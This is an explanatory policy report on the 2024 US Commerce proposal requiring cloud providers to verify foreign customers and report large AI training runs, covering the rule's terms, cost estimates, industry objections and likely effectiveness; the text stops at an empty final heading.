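# Cloud providers' objections to the 2024 US proposal on customer identification and AI training reports

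## What would the proposed rule have required of cloud providers?

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power over the internet. American providers would have had to check who their foreign customers were, and to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model on their machines. The industry objected to the cost, doubted that the checks would work and warned of losing business to foreign competitors. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, had the most at stake.

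The proposed rule would have applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choosing. A customer who rents a virtual server, for example, can install any operating system and any program on it, while the provider maintains the hardware. Commerce defined IaaS broadly. The preamble to the proposed rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), includes free trials, whole machines rented to a single customer, proxy services and content delivery networks, but not domain name registration. The duties would have applied to every US person that offered IaaS, including US resellers, but not to foreign subsidiaries of US companies.

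### The problem and the two executive orders

Foreign attackers rent American servers because the traffic carries a US internet address and so looks domestic, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. The Bureau of Industry and Security said attackers used rented servers to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, then quickly moved to replacement servers. Foreign resellers, who buy US cloud capacity and sell it on, made attackers harder to trace. An investigator can serve a legal demand on a US provider, but the provider may know only the reseller, and the reseller may never have asked its own customers who they were.

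President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to deal with this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account. Providers would also keep records of the person's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet protocol (IP) addresses. Such a duty to establish who a customer is before serving them is called know-your-customer (KYC) and is familiar from banking. The order also allowed Commerce to exempt providers with good security practices, and to restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons or whole countries.

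Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. On 24 September 2021 it published an advance notice, a request for views that precedes a draft rule, and gave the public until 25 October to respond. In the notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), Commerce asked whether providers could check foreigners without in practice checking everybody, whether they knew who was using the capacity that resellers sold on, and how European data protection law would affect the new records. Commerce received twenty-one comments. Microsoft and Google Cloud both filed, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*.

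Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. In response to the comments, Commerce dropped the requirement to collect national identification numbers, which it now considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and confirmed that foreign subsidiaries were outside the rule.

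AI entered through a second order. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) carries its text. Section 4.2(c) gave Commerce 90 days to propose that providers report foreign customers' training of large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and that they cut off foreign resellers who would not supply the same reports. Section 4.2(d) allowed 180 days for a proposal that foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. Commerce put everything into one document and published it on 29 January 2024, the 91st day. (Trump rescinded the second order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.)

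### Identifying foreign customers

Each provider would have had to keep a written customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size, products and risks. The regulatory text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals. The provider would first have had to determine whether the customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the rule would not have covered the account. It would have covered the account of a Delaware company if one foreign owner held a quarter of the shares.

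Separating foreign customers from American ones would have affected Americans too, because a provider cannot tell that a customer is American without asking, and it would have had to do "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. It is unclear how much information providers would have had to collect from Americans. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. But the regulatory text requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.

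That list, which the provider had to obtain before opening an account, ran as follows:

- the full legal name, or every name under which a business operated;
- the address and the places from which the customer would use the service, plus, for a company, the jurisdiction of its incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or virtual currency wallet;
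- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which anyone reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item cannot exist before the account does. In practice it meant a running log.

Providers would then have had to verify customers' identities. They could use documents, other methods or both, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" that they knew the customer's true identity. Each CIP would also have had to specify what the provider would do when verification failed: when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use in the meantime, when to close the account, and how a legitimate customer could seek redress.

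Providers would have kept these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The identity files stayed with the provider, under limits on which employees and outsiders could see them, until law enforcement asked. What went to Commerce was a certification, first on adopting the CIP and then every year. According to the text in AGORA, it included:

- the tools the provider used to verify identities and to detect malicious activity;
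- its number of IaaS customers;
- a list of its foreign resellers;
- the number of accounts held by foreign customers it had not verified, with the date on which it would shut each one down if that did not change.

A new provider would have had to certify its customer identification program (CIP) before serving its first foreign customer. Commerce could have demanded a copy of any provider's CIP within ten calendar days, conducted compliance assessments and requested an audit. The department expected to give the industry about a year from the final rule to comply.

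US providers would also have had to ensure that each foreign reseller had a CIP meeting the same standards for identification and records, and to collect the resellers' certifications and submit them annually. If there was evidence that a reseller had no working CIP, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 calendar days to end the relationship. Commerce asked for comment on the contractual difficulties of dropping a reseller.

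### Reporting AI training

The second duty covered far fewer customers but required providers to give the government much more information about each. A provider would have had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning one with a foreign person that results or could result in training an AI model of the kind the rule targets. Commerce took its definition of knowledge from its export control regulations. It includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A provider that suspected a large training run and chose not to look would therefore have had no defense. In their annual certification, providers would also have had to describe the tools they used to detect such training runs, which presupposes that they had some.

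"Transaction" meant any transfer of value, so the reporting duty covered much more than ordinary rental contracts. In one example in AGORA's copy of the text, a US cloud company invests in a foreign firm and provides part of the investment as credits for its own computing infrastructure. The deal is a covered transaction if the company has reason to believe that the firm will use the credits to train a model of the targeted kind. In another example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the model does not at first meet the technical conditions. The transaction becomes reportable once adjustments during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them.

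The report was due within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of the provider's learning of it. Foreign resellers had the same 15 days to report to their US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report identified the customer in roughly the detail of the CIP list, payment details and IP addresses included. It then described the training run:

- the estimated number of computational operations;
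- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of the AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the work;
- the customer's policies for protecting the model weights, the learned numerical values that determine a model's outputs;
- any security incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to weights or source code.

Much of this information is about how a customer runs its own business. The preamble describes a much narrower duty. There, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, and invited suggestions for anything further.

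The reporting requirement would have applied to models that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or had other "technical parameters of concern", and that could aid or automate parts of a cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities or deceiving people into giving up passwords. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk. The proposed rule set no numerical threshold for the technical conditions. Commerce would define them later in interpretive rules and revise those rules as the technology changed. Commenters soon objected to the lack of a threshold.

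Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, included a stopgap test that applied until Commerce decided otherwise. A model counted as having the relevant capabilities if its training required more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations and took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals, and it is the usual unit for measuring the computation used in AI training. Running at full capacity, a cluster capable of exactly 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

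### Exemption, special measures and penalties

A provider could have applied for an exemption from the CIP duty if it ran an abuse deterrence program to detect and stop misuse of its services. The program needed approval from the board or a senior manager. It had to list "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or anomalous account activity, and provide for detecting them, responding to them and updating the list. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided on each application after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would have looked favorably on applicants that voluntarily helped law enforcement with investigations, and on those that belonged to a consortium that used privacy-preserving methods to share data on abuse.

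Under the proposal, Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time, and a provider's exemption did not cover its foreign resellers, each of which needed a separate finding. The training report requirement still applied to exempt providers. Each report had to name the customer and its beneficial owners, so they still needed a way to identify their largest foreign AI customers.

The proposal's harshest tool was special measures, which would have let the Secretary prohibit accounts, or attach conditions to them, for a foreign person with a pattern of using US IaaS in malicious activity or of supplying it for that purpose. The measures could also apply to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people did either. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consider whether it would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure would lapse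 after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The proposal is inconsistent about timing. Under the preamble, determinations would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulatory text, providers would not have to act for at least 180 days.

Violations would have carried penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the underlying transaction. A provider that failed to report a $50 million training contract could have been fined up to $100 million. Willful violations would have been crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

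### Who commented

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce received nearly 500 submissions (Friedman, 2024, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*), compared with 21 for the advance notice. Two hyperscalers, AWS and Microsoft, objected in their own names, and the trade press covered both filings (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*; Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Google Cloud had filed comments on the 2021 notice. NetChoice (2024), a trade association that represents both Amazon and Google, opposed the 2024 proposal, but its letter does not establish Google's own view of it.

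The broadest industry objection was a joint letter from eleven associations, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) posted on its website. The other signatories included the Information Technology Industry Council, the National Foreign Trade Council, the Cybersecurity Coalition, a Japanese electronics association and German industry's Washington representative. At least four of the eleven also filed separate comments: CCIA (2024), the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). BSA (2024), a software industry group, did not sign the joint letter but sent its own comments on 25 April.

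Groups outside the industry also responded to the proposal. The think tank ITIF criticized it in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), as did the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), which works on privacy, also filed comments, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) expressed concern about the collection of user data. The Institute for Security and Technology, or IST, convened companies and people with experience of KYC in banking to work out what an abuse deterrence program should contain.

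## What would the rule have cost providers, in money and in customers?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposed rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, according to the regulatory impact analysis it published with the proposal. Trade associations thought even the upper figure was far too low. They also expected providers to lose foreign customers, and the analysis includes no estimate of that loss.

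### Commerce's estimate

The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies it would be regulating. For the low estimate, it counted 25 core firms and assumed that 20 of them would need to write a CIP because the others had already done the work. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's figures, for a total of 1,837 firms, although it acknowledged that most of these resellers probably did not sell cloud services.

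Commerce then assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that fell under the rule. An operations manager would need about 20 minutes to collect and verify a customer's details. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overhead, each check would cost $39. Writing the CIP would take the same manager two weeks and cost $9,440. The table shows the annual totals, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent.

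| Annual cost to the industry | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Identifying and verifying customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
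| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

(The published range starts slightly lower, at $270,672, because Commerce paired the low total at a 3 percent discount rate with the high total at 7 percent.)

In both columns, revising paperwork costs more than checking customers. The low estimate implies that the 20 core firms would together open only 2,000 covered accounts a year, which is hard to believe because the group presumably included the hyperscalers.

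Commerce's estimate left out several costs. It counted the time of managers and lawyers but not of engineers, and it included nothing for software, secure storage or outside verification services. It counted only new accounts, though under the preamble providers would also have collected data on existing customers. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, which providers treat as a trade secret, and it assumed that all of them would comply, so it counted no cost for cutting any of them off. It also overstated some costs by assuming that every firm would pay for its own customer identification program. A US reseller could have adopted its supplier's program, and a provider with an exemption would not have needed one.

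The analysis gives no monetary figure for benefits because Commerce said it lacked the data to calculate one. Commerce also could not say with certainty how many attacks there were, only that their potential costs were "undoubtedly high". The analysis therefore cannot show whether the rule's benefits would exceed even the lowest estimate of its cost. ITIF complained that the administration had published too little evidence about the threat for anyone to weigh the costs against it.

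### The industry's figures

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, disputed nearly every number in Commerce's calculation. It argued that the census category closest to the proposal's definition of IaaS was computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had over 17,000 entities in 2021. If each paid the average cost in Commerce's high estimate, about $93,500 a year, the total would be roughly $1.6 billion a year. But the category includes data processing, so it probably counts many firms that don't rent out servers. The Coalition itself wanted a narrower definition that would leave out blog hosts and proxy services.

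The Coalition also argued that Commerce had undercounted accounts, citing nearly 200 million live websites and the billions of people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), services that encrypt a user's internet traffic. Those figures are worldwide totals of existing sites and users, not counts of new accounts at American providers, and the Coalition didn't say how many new accounts its members open. Still, a ceiling of 1,000 foreign accounts a year cannot be right for a company that sells to almost anyone in the world with a payment card.

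The cost depends heavily on the number of accounts. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would pay about $39 million at Commerce's estimated cost per check, nearly a quarter of Commerce's high estimate for the entire industry. The checks would take some 330,000 hours, the work of about 160 full-time employees. If the provider earned a tenth of the $48.6 billion that SIIA gave as the American IaaS industry's revenue, the checks would cost 0.8 percent of its revenue. That would be a real expense but not a ruinous one, and a company of that size would automate much of the work.

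The Coalition also disputed the figure of $39 a check. It cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported that each KYC review cost them $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time employees on this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month.

These figures are a poor guide to cloud accounts. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in showing that compliance is expensive. A review that takes a month or more resembles what a bank does before it takes on a large corporate client, not a check on a developer who wants a virtual server. At those prices, the provider in the illustration would spend between $500 million and $4.5 billion a year, and the upper figure is over 90 percent of its assumed revenue. The proposal did not require such a program, and no provider would run one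 for ordinary customers.

The comparison is fairer for corporate customers, because providers would have had to identify their beneficial owners. The Coalition wrote that providers rarely if ever ask about these owners. Most ownership information is not public, and even for listed companies the public record covers only direct shareholders. Providers would also have had to keep the information current. Twenty minutes might be enough to identify an individual with a credit card, but not the owners of a company held through holding companies in several countries.

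The Coalition's most useful figure is one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and upwards of $1 million to set up a CIP, more than a hundred times Commerce's estimate of $9,440. The member is anonymous and the estimate comes without a breakdown, but it is more realistic in the kind of work it counts, because Commerce's includes no engineers' time. The Coalition explained that sign-up systems exist mainly to take payments, so a provider would have to hire a verification company and rebuild the process around its service. Part of this expense depends on the Coalition's assumption that providers would compare identity documents with live images of customers. The proposal allowed verification without documents, but the Coalition answered that the proposal set no standard for what would suffice, and that the risk of fines would push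 providers towards the strictest method.

SIIA estimated the industry-wide cost at $2.5 billion a year, about 15 times Commerce's high estimate. It took the share of revenue that American banks had spent on KYC compliance in 2019, which was 5.2 percent, or $25 billion, and applied that percentage to IaaS revenue. The calculation used no data about cloud providers except their revenue. Banks operate under decades of money-laundering law, and SIIA argued elsewhere in its comments that cloud providers had no comparable legal framework.

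The objection about small firms does not depend on these totals, none of which is reliable. Setting up a CIP costs much the same whether a provider has a thousand customers or a million. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the expense would deter new entrants and take money from small providers' other security work, and asked for requirements that varied with a provider's size and risk. Commerce had considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea because attackers could have used the exempt ones. It did, however, invite comment on whether small resellers would find a CIP harder to develop.

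CCIA predicted that providers would be unable to offer many free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. A $39 identity check is expensive for an account that brings in no revenue, but CCIA did not name a provider that planned to withdraw a free service.

### Screening Americans to find foreigners

Commerce based its estimate on accounts that would be subject to the rule, but the objectors replied that providers would have to screen everyone. ITIF argued that if a provider accepted a customer's word that he was American, any foreigner could avoid the checks by claiming to be one. BSA expected providers to examine documents in many languages and search for the owners of every business customer, whatever its size or risk.

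The regulatory text supports the providers more than the preamble does, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security limited verification to foreigners. Under the text, an account would have been exempt from the other requirements only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. The cost would have depended heavily on how much checking of Americans this required. If the provider in the illustration opened three American accounts for every foreign one and checked them all the same way, its annual cost would rise from $39 million to about $156 million.

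To avoid most of this, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed letting providers treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or certified that it was a US person. It also proposed exempting services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. This would have been cheap, but it would have reopened the gap that ITIF described, since foreign attackers already rent American servers to get US internet addresses.

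CCIA and the Coalition also argued that Commerce had no authority over purely domestic transactions. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The associations reasoned that if providers could comply only by collecting information from Americans, the rule would regulate sales between Americans that involved no foreign interest. They cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision on the limits of the statute.

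The argument is serious but not conclusive. *Dames & Moore* arose from American claims against Iran, and the Court did not decide whether the government may make companies question Americans to find their foreign customers. Commerce could have replied that the questions were incidental to regulating foreign accounts, and that an account left the program once the provider established that it was American. CCIA objected that companies would have to keep Americans' data in case of an audit. Commerce had not settled that point and had asked for comment on whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that only US persons owned and used.

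CCIA and the Coalition made a second argument from the same statute, which bars the president from regulating the flow of information across borders, even indirectly. They said proxy services and content delivery networks, which Commerce meant to cover, exist to carry information. This is a good reason to take those services out of the definition, but a weaker argument against checks on people who rent servers to run their own software.

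### The risk of losing foreign customers

According to Friedman, AWS warned in its filing that the rule would work against national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to less secure servers that customers run themselves. AWS also warned that compliance would divert resources from more effective work against attackers. Friedman reported that Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

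The associations said providers could lose business in several ways. BSA worried that if customers had to wait for an American provider to verify them, a foreign provider that let them start at once would look more attractive. Providers could have shortened the wait by allowing restricted use during verification, but only once the customer had supplied the required information.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the strongest reaction from companies that did not want to reveal their owners, and thought foreign providers could also charge less because they would have no compliance costs. For AI developers, the problem was confidentiality. SIIA wrote that many would refuse to disclose how they trained their models, leaving providers legally required to report information they could not make customers supply. Existing contracts did not cover such requests, so providers would have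 had to renegotiate them. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a law firm's overview of the submissions, also mentions the fear that AI developers acting in good faith would take their business abroad.

These predictions about incentives are reasonable, but little evidence supports them. The Coalition's and the Chamber's filings contain no survey of customers and no example of one who had left or threatened to. AWS qualified its prediction with "potentially". SIIA thought customers could "easily" move their workloads. That may be true of someone choosing a first provider, but a company that has built its systems around one cloud would have to rebuild some of them to leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that four large providers dominated the market, so a customer with large needs would also have had few alternatives.

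The proposal's exclusion of foreign subsidiaries would have reduced the losses. A subsidiary that ran its own data centers abroad could have served local customers without a customer identification program (CIP). But a subsidiary that resold its American parent's services would seem to count as a foreign reseller, and would then have needed a CIP.

Customers already gave providers some identifying information, and Commerce believed that many providers already collected what the rule required. An individual who paid by card would have faced only a few more questions. Corporate customers would have noticed a much bigger change, because the questions about owners and the duty to report changes of ownership were new. The risk of losing business was therefore greatest among companies and large AI developers, who also spend the most.

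### Privacy, Europe and the allies

Some associations worried more about how foreign governments would react than about how customers would. Companies that move personal data from the European Union to the United States rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023. The EU's highest court had struck down its predecessor, Privacy Shield. SIIA argued that a rule requiring American companies to collect foreigners' data, and in some cases to report it to the US government, would raise doubts about the new framework too.

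Voci linked the proposal to European efforts to favor local cloud companies. The French certification scheme SecNumCloud, for example, was likely to exclude American providers, and some drafts of an EU-wide scheme required non-EU providers to keep data in Europe. ITIF pointed to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. France and other EU countries had used the mere possibility of such demands to justify restrictions on American firms, and ITIF expected them to use the training reports the same way.

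This is the best-supported part of the competitiveness case, because it rests on things European governments had already done. But those actions also show that the governments didn't need a new American rule to act. The proposal would have given them another argument, though ITIF's claim that the EU would "inevitably" retaliate goes too far. Commerce said little in reply to the privacy concern. It said it had tried to keep the rule consistent with international obligations, "either because the specific information requested is not protected" or because exemptions applied, but it didn't say which exemptions. Names, home addresses and payment details are ordinary examples of personal data.

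Objectors also saw a danger in keeping the records. The Global Network Initiative warned of large collections of personal data, and ITIF noted that hackers might break into providers' systems to steal scanned identity documents. BSA wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years, partly because European allies expect companies to hold no more data than they need. CCIA said foreign governments could demand the records that resellers in their countries would have to keep, or copy the rule and use it against journalists and dissidents.

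The training reports raised another legal problem because providers would have had to send them to the government without any request from law enforcement. SIIA argued that the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers, forbids them from handing over names, addresses and payment details without legal process. Voci made the same objection but noted that the act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. Providers could perhaps have made consent a condition of service for large training runs, though a foreign AI company might well have refused.

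To reduce friction with allies, Voci proposed applying the CIP duty only to customers from countries of concern, and the Chamber wanted the same limit on the training reports. As a fallback, Voci asked Commerce to exempt customers from countries with close security or trade ties to the United States, including NATO members and free trade partners. Such an exemption would have spared most European customers and removed much of the diplomatic problem. It would have saved providers less than it seems, because they would still have had to determine each customer's country.

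## Would the identity checks and training reports have worked?

Identity checks would probably have caught careless attackers and left investigators better records, but would have done little against the state-backed hackers who worried the government most. Commerce could have learned from the training reports which foreign customers were renting enough computing power to train a very large model, but not reliably what they were doing with it. The reporting requirement, as drafted, also probably conflicted with a federal privacy law.

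### How attackers get accounts

Attackers get cloud accounts by signing up as ordinary customers, using stolen identities or credit cards, or breaking into other people's accounts, according to *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. A customer identification program would have deterred some of those who sign up under their own names, and identity thieves would have needed more convincing details. But it would not have stopped attackers from taking over accounts whose owners had already passed the check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, many of them dormant.

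SIIA (2024) added that attackers could buy through third parties who hid the real owner, and that large numbers of false identities would make investigations harder. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), whose members include cloud providers, thought capable attackers could supply valid company details that raised no suspicion.

A rule aimed only at foreigners also gives attackers more reason to look American. NSTAC noted that they can do so with a US internet address, internet phone number and postal address. This was probably the proposal's weakest point, because providers would have fully verified only foreign customers, and Commerce never said how closely providers had to examine someone who claimed to be American.

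Attackers could also have moved to foreign providers, which SIIA feared would cooperate less with American investigators. That would have hurt agencies that rely on American subpoenas and warrants. But driving attackers abroad would have been a partial success, because they would have lost the American addresses that disguised them.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, some commenters on the 2021 notice had already told Commerce that attackers were savvy enough to avoid any identity check. But Commerce also wanted records for investigators, and those can be useful even when the name is false. A customer using a false name still has to pay and connect from somewhere, and investigators can compare those details across accounts. The records would have helped most with foreign resellers, some of which might otherwise have kept none.

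### The advisory committee's finding

The objectors relied heavily on a report by NSTAC. The White House had asked the committee in December 2022 to study foreign attackers' use of American infrastructure, and its members approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023. They found that making providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse and might cause friction with allies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the finding in full and asked Commerce to withdraw the proposed rule.

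The finding is not independent of the industry, because executives from two of the three hyperscalers helped lead a study of a rule that their companies would have had to follow. The minutes of the meeting, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), show that Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom chaired the subcommittee behind the report, while Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the full committee. Tan put the conclusion more cautiously at the meeting, saying that know-your-customer (KYC) requirements "alone" were unlikely to reduce abuse.

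The finding also concerned a slightly different version of the rule, which would have had providers collect national identification numbers. Commerce later dropped that requirement, which made the checks cheaper but no harder to evade. The change therefore does little to answer the committee.

A bigger problem is that the committee had little evidence. It acknowledged that nobody had documented the scale of the abuse well. It received no rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, and no indicators specific to foreign attackers. It could not get data to compare identity checks at banks with those at cloud companies. Government briefers could not say which kinds of abuse concerned them most, and one admitted having no data on whether KYC would be useful, though others in government expected it to improve threat monitoring.

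The committee's finding was therefore a judgment based on briefings rather than measurements. The Coalition argued that the lack of evidence counted against the rule, and it is reasonable to expect an agency to justify a costly new duty. But nobody had shown that the checks would fail, either.

Outside the industry, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a more favorable view. They accepted that a CIP would not prevent all misuse but called it an important first step that could deter some attackers. They offered no measurements either. They wanted Commerce to keep revising the requirements with providers' help, and to persuade allies to adopt similar ones so that attackers could not just switch to a foreign company.

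### Abuse deterrence programs

The industry's alternative was to watch what accounts do. NSTAC described methods that some providers already used. At sign-up, they blocked automated registrations and looked for mismatches, such as a postal address in one place and an internet address in another. They limited how much computing power new customers could use until those customers had earned some trust. Some companies trained machine learning models on past abuse and used the models to refuse accounts or score them for risk. Providers also checked running accounts for unusual patterns of use and payment.

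These methods can catch an American criminal or a hijacked account, which a check on foreigners' identities cannot. NSTAC therefore recommended that government and industry agree on best practices before Commerce issued any rules on collecting data.

The industry had taken a similar position for years. In 2021, according to Inside Cybersecurity, Microsoft and Google Cloud asked Commerce to walk back the identity requirement, saying their existing measures already met the government's aims. Microsoft was concerned about relying on providers to verify national identity when attackers were so sophisticated. By 2024, according to Friedman, Microsoft wanted a more targeted requirement that had providers collect only the most useful data. Google Cloud's 2021 comments predate both the draft rule and the idea of training reports, so they show its view of identity checks in general but not of the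 2024 proposal.

The two approaches overlap more than the industry suggested. A provider can compare a customer's postal address with an internet address only if it has asked for the postal address. The industry also had little proof that its own methods worked. NSTAC wrote that they played a significant role in raising attackers' costs, but it gave no figures, and attackers were abusing American servers despite them.

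Several commenters found the proposed exemption for providers with such programs too vague to rely on. BSA could not tell which controls would be enough, how long Commerce would take to decide or what a provider had to do while it waited. USCBC called the exemption "vague and discretionary". Commerce could revoke it at any time, so a provider might have paid for a deterrence program and then had to build a CIP as well. The Coalition also pointed out that providers had to consider suspicious identity documents as part of the program, which seemed to assume that exempt providers would still collect identity documents.

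Most of these problems were in the drafting, and Commerce could have fixed them. IST thought the exemption could work if Commerce gave providers time to build their programs, listed the minimum elements of a program and followed a fair procedure before revoking an approval. BSA wanted providers to qualify automatically if they met recognized standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. That would have been simpler, but those certifications mostly cover how well a company protects its own systems, not how well it spots customers who attack other people's systems. SIIA went furthest and wanted Commerce to require deterrence practices instead of customer identification programs.

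### What providers can see of a training run

The training reports would have required providers to describe work that their customers keep private. The Coalition wrote that providers cannot monitor what customers run and so have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training an AI model. BSA added that contracts and some foreign laws restrict providers' access to customers' data. USCBC thought customers would not store sensitive data with a company that could look at it.

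SIIA conceded that providers can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. They need this information for billing, and they could have used it to fill in part of the proposed report. A provider knows who is paying and which chips it has rented out, and it can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and the hours of use. But it would have had to ask the customer how the model was trained, how its weights were protected and whether anyone had stolen them.

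The largest runs would be conspicuous. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and averages 40 percent of that speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so they need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the figure in President Biden's order. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. Either way, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 each.

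Few customers could afford that, and a provider would know each of them well. It could identify them from their invoices without inspecting their data. Under the proposal's broad definition of knowledge, a provider that rented 32,000 AI chips to a foreign AI developer could hardly have claimed not to know.

An invoice does not show what the chips are computing. The customer might be answering users' questions with a finished model, or running scientific simulations. BSA warned that a threshold based on computation would catch some customers who were not training anything. Such a threshold would also miss smaller models with dangerous abilities.

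Feldgoise and Dohmen also pointed out that a developer might spread training across several providers so that none of them saw a run above the threshold. In the example, a customer who rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers would use 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at each. Commerce could have added up the computing used only if it received reports on smaller rentals and could tell that the same customer had made them.

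The temporary test in Biden's order had another gap. It also required a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, so a customer could have avoided it by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. The 10,000 chips in the example have a tenth of that capacity, so their run would not have counted however long it lasted. A cluster ten times the size would have met the test and finished the same run in about 29 days.

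Even a perfect report might not have helped much against cyberattacks. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and so did not need to train their own. The proposal did not explain why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of models and not their use, and they asked the department to explain.

### The missing threshold

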